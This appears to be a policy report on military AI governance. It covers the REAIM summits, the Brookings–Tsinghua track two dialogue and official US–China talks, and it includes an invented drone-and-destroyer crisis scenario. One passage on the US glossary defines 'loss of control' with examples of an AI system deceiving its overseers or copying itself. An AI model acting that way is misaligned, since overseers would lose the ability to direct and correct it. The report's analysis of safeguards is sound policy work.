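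None of this explains the American refusal, and Washington gave no reason in the Reuters account. The Trump administration's objection to UN control over AI does not apply to a voluntary text from outside the UN. Hegseth's strategy, issued less than a month before the summit, may explain the refusal better. His department wants to remove obstacles in testing and certification, so it has little reason to endorse a text that asks for more of both. This is an inference from American policy, though, and the quarrel with Europe may have been reason enough.

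India may have refused to endorse the Blueprint in Seoul because the document refers to international human rights law "as applicable", and India rejects human rights obligations in armed conflict. The Pathways, which India has not endorsed either, include a similar reference.

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described governments in A Coruña as caught in a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side would be better off if both showed restraint, but neither wants to be the only one to do so. An agreement can help if both rivals join it, but the list of endorsers is discouraging. Pakistan endorsed the Pathways without India, Ukraine without Russia, and Japan and the Philippines without China. Greece and Türkiye, which are rivals as well as NATO allies, are an exception. They could try out a crisis-communication arrangement with each other, which would take little effort to begin.

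### The case for continuing

After A Coruña, Harjani and Liu had serious doubts about the future of the summits. Spain had planned to hold the third one in the second half of 2025, and the two thought governments had lost momentum during the delay. Nobody had announced a fourth. Three consensus documents already existed, and Harjani and Liu argued that any further summit should focus on putting safeguards into practice.

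Many governments object more basically that talks between states belong at the UN, where procedures are clear and every member can take part. The summits' hosts, by contrast, decide whom to invite. Small foreign ministries also cannot afford to send experts to every forum. Participants in several consultations told Afina that the summits looked like a Western project, and some worried about double standards. These complaints resemble Russia's, but they come from governments that kept attending. Many of the states that did not endorse the Blueprint returned for the 2025 consultations, so the number of endorsements understates interest in the subject.

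Defenders of the summits answer that REAIM supports the UN's work, and the Netherlands and South Korea did sponsor the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI. Harjani's *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* (July 2026) observed that the Secretary-General's report and the informal talks in Geneva had yet to produce specific areas of consensus. Harjani still sees a use for REAIM on technical matters that do not suit the General Assembly, including the effect of AI on military decision-making. But governments agreed on the main REAIM texts partly because the texts were general, and 40 of the 85 governments in A Coruña still have not accepted the latest one.

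There is some evidence that the consultations influenced governments. African participants reported that many of their countries' strategies on military AI had emerged in 2024 and 2025, and said the consultations had helped start the work. Others said the discussions had informed their legal reviews of new weapons. These claims deserve some caution because South Korea and Spain paid for Afina's study, UNIDIR advises the summits' hosts, and many governments were writing AI policies in those years anyway. The benefit seems clearer for countries that buy military AI from abroad and have few specialists of their own.

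The consultations also gave officials some practice through a UNIDIR exercise, run at each one, in which participants bought AI systems and then dealt with an incident in a fictional scenario. Participants concluded that a decision-support system should show a commander the likely harm to civilians, and that a "success rate" on the screen means little unless the commander knows how the software calculated it. Such details could reduce automation bias more than another statement of principle would. At A Coruña, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office also launched voluntary guidelines for the companies that build these systems, according to UNIDIR (2026).

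Some participants wanted the summits to address escalation more directly, including the possibility that AI could speed up a conventional conflict until it became nuclear. Governments left that scenario out of the Pathways. Giacomo Persi Paoli, who runs UNIDIR's work on security and technology, had defended a gradual approach in Seoul, saying many countries might not take part if the process went "too fast, too soon". The result in A Coruña partly supports his warning, since the text with the most practical measures had the fewest endorsers. But the delay and the transatlantic quarrel came at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the content mattered.

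Kenya is due to host the fourth summit, the first in Africa, in Nairobi on 14–15 April 2027. It announced the meeting on 19 June 2026 and later moved it by a week. In October, Kenyan diplomats held a preparatory event at the UN with South Korea and the Netherlands, according to the Kenyan Ministry of Defence's *Kenya Champions Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Shape Global Security*. The choice of Kenya makes sense because it co-hosted the Seoul summit and hosted both rounds of African consultations.

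The organisers want to concentrate on national capabilities and on preparing institutions to use AI responsibly, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to host global military AI summit in Nairobi in 2027* (2026). Escalation is not among the announced priorities. Harjani would rather see working groups on specific problems, a permanent forum for companies and broader regional consultations than another text to endorse. Crisis communication would be a good subject for the first working group, because governments have already agreed to consider it and nobody has yet worked out how it would keep pace with the weapons.

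## The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and official US–China talks

Neither the United States nor China endorsed the Pathways in A Coruña, but they have discussed AI and its military uses with each other, and experts from the two countries began before their governments did. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing have run a track two dialogue on AI and national security. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

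### Who takes part and who pays

Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired US general who then led Brookings, started the dialogue. In Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a public discussion among participants, Chris Meserole recalled why Brookings wanted the dialogue. Meserole feared that two powers building up military AI without talking to each other could stumble into a conflict neither wanted. Meserole also hoped that rules on AI would begin between two rivals and then spread, as rules on nuclear weapons had.

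The teams consist of scholars, technical experts and former officials. By January 2025 Colin Kahl, Biden's former Pentagon policy chief, led the American side. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, has taken part since the beginning. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have paid for the meetings, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, founded Minderoo.

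The experts meet about twice a year in third countries, and met online during the pandemic. They had few real cases of military AI to study, so they invented crises involving autonomous weapons, systems in space and the deep ocean, and language models that advise commanders. *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024) reports that the two institutes also invited official observers and sent summaries to their governments. CISS also does research for Chinese ministries, including the Foreign Ministry. These connections help ideas reach officials, but make it hard to tell whether a Chinese expert is trying out a new idea or repeating one that Beijing already holds.

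### What the experts agreed and what they only compared

In April 2024 Brookings published several understandings the teams had reached. They agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under "appropriate human oversight or control", a phrase loose enough for either government to accept. They were more definite about nuclear weapons, agreeing that humans must control the final decision to use them and take responsibility for it. But this covers only the last step, and would not stop a president from ordering a launch in response to a false alarm.

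The teams also found that they were using the same words in different ways, so each wrote its own glossary. They chose to compare their definitions rather than seek a compromise. The American team published Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) in August 2024 and has added to it twice, most recently in January 2026. At the 12th round, in Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms about risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

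The definitions of "loss of control" show why this is useful. The American experts use the term to mean that people cannot direct or oversee a system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself. According to Tsinghua CISS, the Chinese experts first define what counts as control, then treat anything short of that as a loss of control. If control requires an operator to have time to check a recommendation, an operator who is too rushed to check it has lost control in the Chinese sense, but probably not in the American one. A government that received an urgent message about a "loss of control" would need to know which definition the sender was using.

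The American glossary defines "meaningful human control", although the US government avoids the term. The definition requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions, to know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and to be properly trained on a weapon designed and tested for effective control. Brookings stresses that none of its definitions is official.

### Four phases of a crisis

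In November 2025 members of both teams published an exchange on how an AI-powered military crisis might unfold. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divides such a crisis into four phases:

- **Initiation:** a system fails technically, or a government uses it in a provocative or dangerous way, knowingly or not.
- **Action:** the other side sees the system do something, without necessarily knowing why.
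- **Effect:** the action kills people or damages property, forces or the environment.
- **Response:** the harmed state limits the damage, fights back or retaliates, possibly with AI systems that can fail in turn.

Governments would still have to choose which dangers to tackle first. The usual method is to multiply an event's probability by its seriousness, but Sisson concedes that there is no accepted way to estimate the probability. The alternatives are to count the scenarios that experts can foresee, or to start with the systems closest to deployment. Sun Chenghao of CISS preferred the second, while watching for immature technology that might suddenly enter use.

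Kahl replied to Sisson with eight possible measures. Four would prepare the two sides in advance: a shared classification of failures and incidents, common definitions of dangerous actions, an exchange of testing methods (though not code), and notice of military exercises that use AI. Three would apply during an encounter or after it: both governments would require a person to authorise any use of weapons in routine encounters, follow standard procedures for communicating when a system has unintended effects, and protect official channels against AI-generated fakes. In the last, each side would promise not to use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command systems.

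Kahl acknowledged that verification is difficult. A drone that runs AI software looks much like one that does not, and an inspection thorough enough to tell them apart could expose military secrets. Most of the eight measures avoid this problem because they involve communication between governments rather than inspections. The promise of human authorisation is still hard to verify, because a rival cannot see whether a person or a machine gave the order to fire.

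Sun also warned that in many systems said to keep a person in charge, the person gives only formal approval and has little real chance to intervene. Sun therefore wanted governments to be able to demonstrate human control as well as assert it. Neither Sun nor Kahl explained how a navy could do this without revealing how its weapons work.

In the June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian of Peking University proposes a crisis channel that officials would use only to establish whether an anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading". They would exchange a short list of facts: when the problem occurred, what it affected, how confident they were about who caused it, any signs of spoofing, and what they had done to contain it. They would leave blame for later. This is sensible because a government is more likely to share facts quickly if doing so does not mean admitting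 fault.

### An invented example: a drone near a destroyer

The following case is invented. In peacetime, an unarmed US surveillance drone is following a Chinese destroyer in the South China Sea.

**Initiation.** A fault in the drone's navigation software makes it misjudge its position. Kahl's notices of exercises would not cover a routine flight. But if the two navies had exchanged testing methods and agreed on how to classify failures, the Chinese officers would at least know that such drones sometimes misjudge their position. They might then spend less time working out whether an accident was possible, though they would have no more time overall.

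**Action.** The drone turns and dives towards the ship. The destroyer's air-defence software labels this an attack and recommends firing within 40 seconds. Under Kahl's rule, the software could not fire until an officer approved. The officer could use the 40 seconds to radio the drone's operators or see whether it changed course. Sun's warning matters most here. If the screen shows only the word "hostile" and a button, and the officer has learned to trust the software, approval may delay the shot by two or three seconds without adding any judgment.

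The officer fires, and wreckage from the drone hits the deck and kills two sailors. The standard procedures for unintended effects would require the American commander to report the malfunction at once, in a form that Chinese officers recognise. The report could arrive before leaders in Beijing concluded that the United States had attacked them.

Chinese commanders propose a strike on the ship that launched the drone, while US commanders see that China has destroyed an American aircraft and is moving its forces. The Americans use Qi's channel to report when the fault began and to say that they know of no other affected drones, have found no sign of hacking and are recalling the rest. Agreed codes allow Beijing to confirm that the message came from Washington. Chinese radar operators can then watch whether the other drones turn back. This could give both governments several hours before they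 have to make an irreversible decision.

A hotline can be valuable even if it doesn't resolve any disputes. Dong Ting of CISS writes, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, that during the Cuban missile crisis the Americans needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one message from Khrushchev. Washington and Moscow set up a direct link the following year. Their basic disputes remained, but Dong credits the link with giving leaders a few hours to think in later crises.

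In the example, however, the measures save the most time after the officer has fired and the least in the 40 seconds before. An attacker could also falsely claim that its drone had malfunctioned, so the channel would work best for facts that the other side can check, such as the recall. The channel also depends on the other side answering. The United States and China already have two known crisis lines, one from 1998 and a military one from 2008, according to Lawfare. But in February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

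### Official talks from Geneva to Washington

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to begin official talks on AI. Xiao and Zhu predicted the following April that military AI would probably be too sensitive for the agenda. The two governments held one meeting, in Geneva in May 2024. Sun calls it "a cautious but meaningful step". Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, calls it "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He says the diplomats had not prepared properly, so the delegations arrived with different expectations about what they would discuss and achieve. Hass was not in government at the time, but the lack of a second meeting under Biden supports his judgment.

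The leaders had more success in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not say how either side would show it was complying, and they did not include conventional weapons.

Progress then stalled. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, China raised AI as a subject for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but the leaders did not discuss it in depth and nothing had followed by early May 2026. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to open government talks on AI. Hass expected the talks to concentrate on cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure, which worried both governments most.

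Both governments made the talks harder for themselves. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) complained that Washington wanted to discuss shared risks while expanding sanctions and export controls, but also criticised Beijing for not setting out a public agenda, which let the Americans propose most of the subjects. As a modest start, Xiao suggested that each government name emergency contacts for AI incidents.

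US and Chinese teams discussed AI during economic and trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the United States had announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. But the Washington summit that month ended without a formal agreement on AI, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

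A general channel for AI incidents would not necessarily help the destroyer's captain. Officials would have to connect it to military commanders and use it often enough to trust it. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend copying the two countries' existing talks on military safety at sea. They think such talks last when officials meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and see some practical benefit. Attaching the AI talks to trade negotiations could make the meetings more regular, but a tariff dispute could then interrupt them.

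Some American sceptics worry more that the talks will lead to enforceable limits on American AI than that they will fail. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market think tank R Street, warns that such limits would help other countries catch up, and points out that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks. Yet R Street supports crisis channels, because they would not constrain American developers. An incident channel therefore has a better political chance than a treaty, at least in Washington.

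### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The only detailed account of an agreement on military AI comes from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, who described it on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) But he also described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

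The first commitment would cover the officer on the destroyer, but the second probably would not, since shooting down one drone is hardly a major operation, although it could lead to one. Neither settles whether pressing a button is enough human involvement, a question raised before A Coruña.

Trump said the two countries needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said they should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Xiao reports that Xi had used nearly the same words about AI in general at a conference in Shanghai in July. The Chinese wording is compatible with Bessent's account, but it may just repeat an existing slogan, so it does not confirm a new military promise.

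No written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026). By 28 November neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Trump and Xi could put it in writing at the G20 summit in Miami, where they are due to meet again in mid-December.

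### Did the experts influence the governments?

The order of events is consistent with the dialogue having influenced the official talks. The experts published their understanding on nuclear weapons seven months before Biden and Xi made a similar statement. Kahl proposed standard procedures for communicating about accidents, and Qi proposed a crisis channel, before the United States announced one. In June 2026 Sun suggested extending the principle of human control beyond nuclear weapons to other strategic systems, and according to Bessent, the leaders went further in November.

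Several people involved claim some of the credit. Kahl told the Brookings audience in January 2025 that the team was proud to see the two presidents endorse a principle the experts had agreed on. Forrest traced the presidents' agreement to the publication of a "common glossary". That seems unlikely, because each side wrote its own glossary, and definitions of AI terms would not have persuaded a government to make a promise about nuclear weapons. Qi says more generally that track two talks have had "tangible policy impact", but gives no example. All three have an interest in the dialogue's reputation, and Forrest's foundation helped pay for it.

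There are other explanations for the nuclear statement. The broader American promise with Britain and France dates from 2022, when Kahl was still at the Pentagon, so it cannot have come from the experts' 2024 understanding. The Lima statement was new in that Xi joined an American president in making it. The Chinese experts may have helped with that, since CISS was sending reports to its government, but none of these accounts quotes a Chinese official who says so. The principle was also easy to think of, since few leaders would want to tell the public that a machine might decide to start a nuclear war.

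Other participants claim less for the dialogue. Xiao told the same Brookings audience that it had built understanding among the experts, but that tension between the two countries had limited its progress. David Edelman, an American member and former official, argues in Brookings' podcast that officials rarely have time for long studies and need outsiders to develop ideas, which governments can then use or disown. This is plausible, but a government that adopts an idea need not say where it came from, which makes the outsiders' influence hard to trace. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, has argued that nothing can substitute for direct talks between governments, even if they begin modestly.

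The incident channel may provide better evidence of influence. If the two governments agree to exchange something close to Qi's short list of facts and leave blame for later, coincidence will be a less likely explanation than if they agree on a hotline alone, which many people could have thought of.
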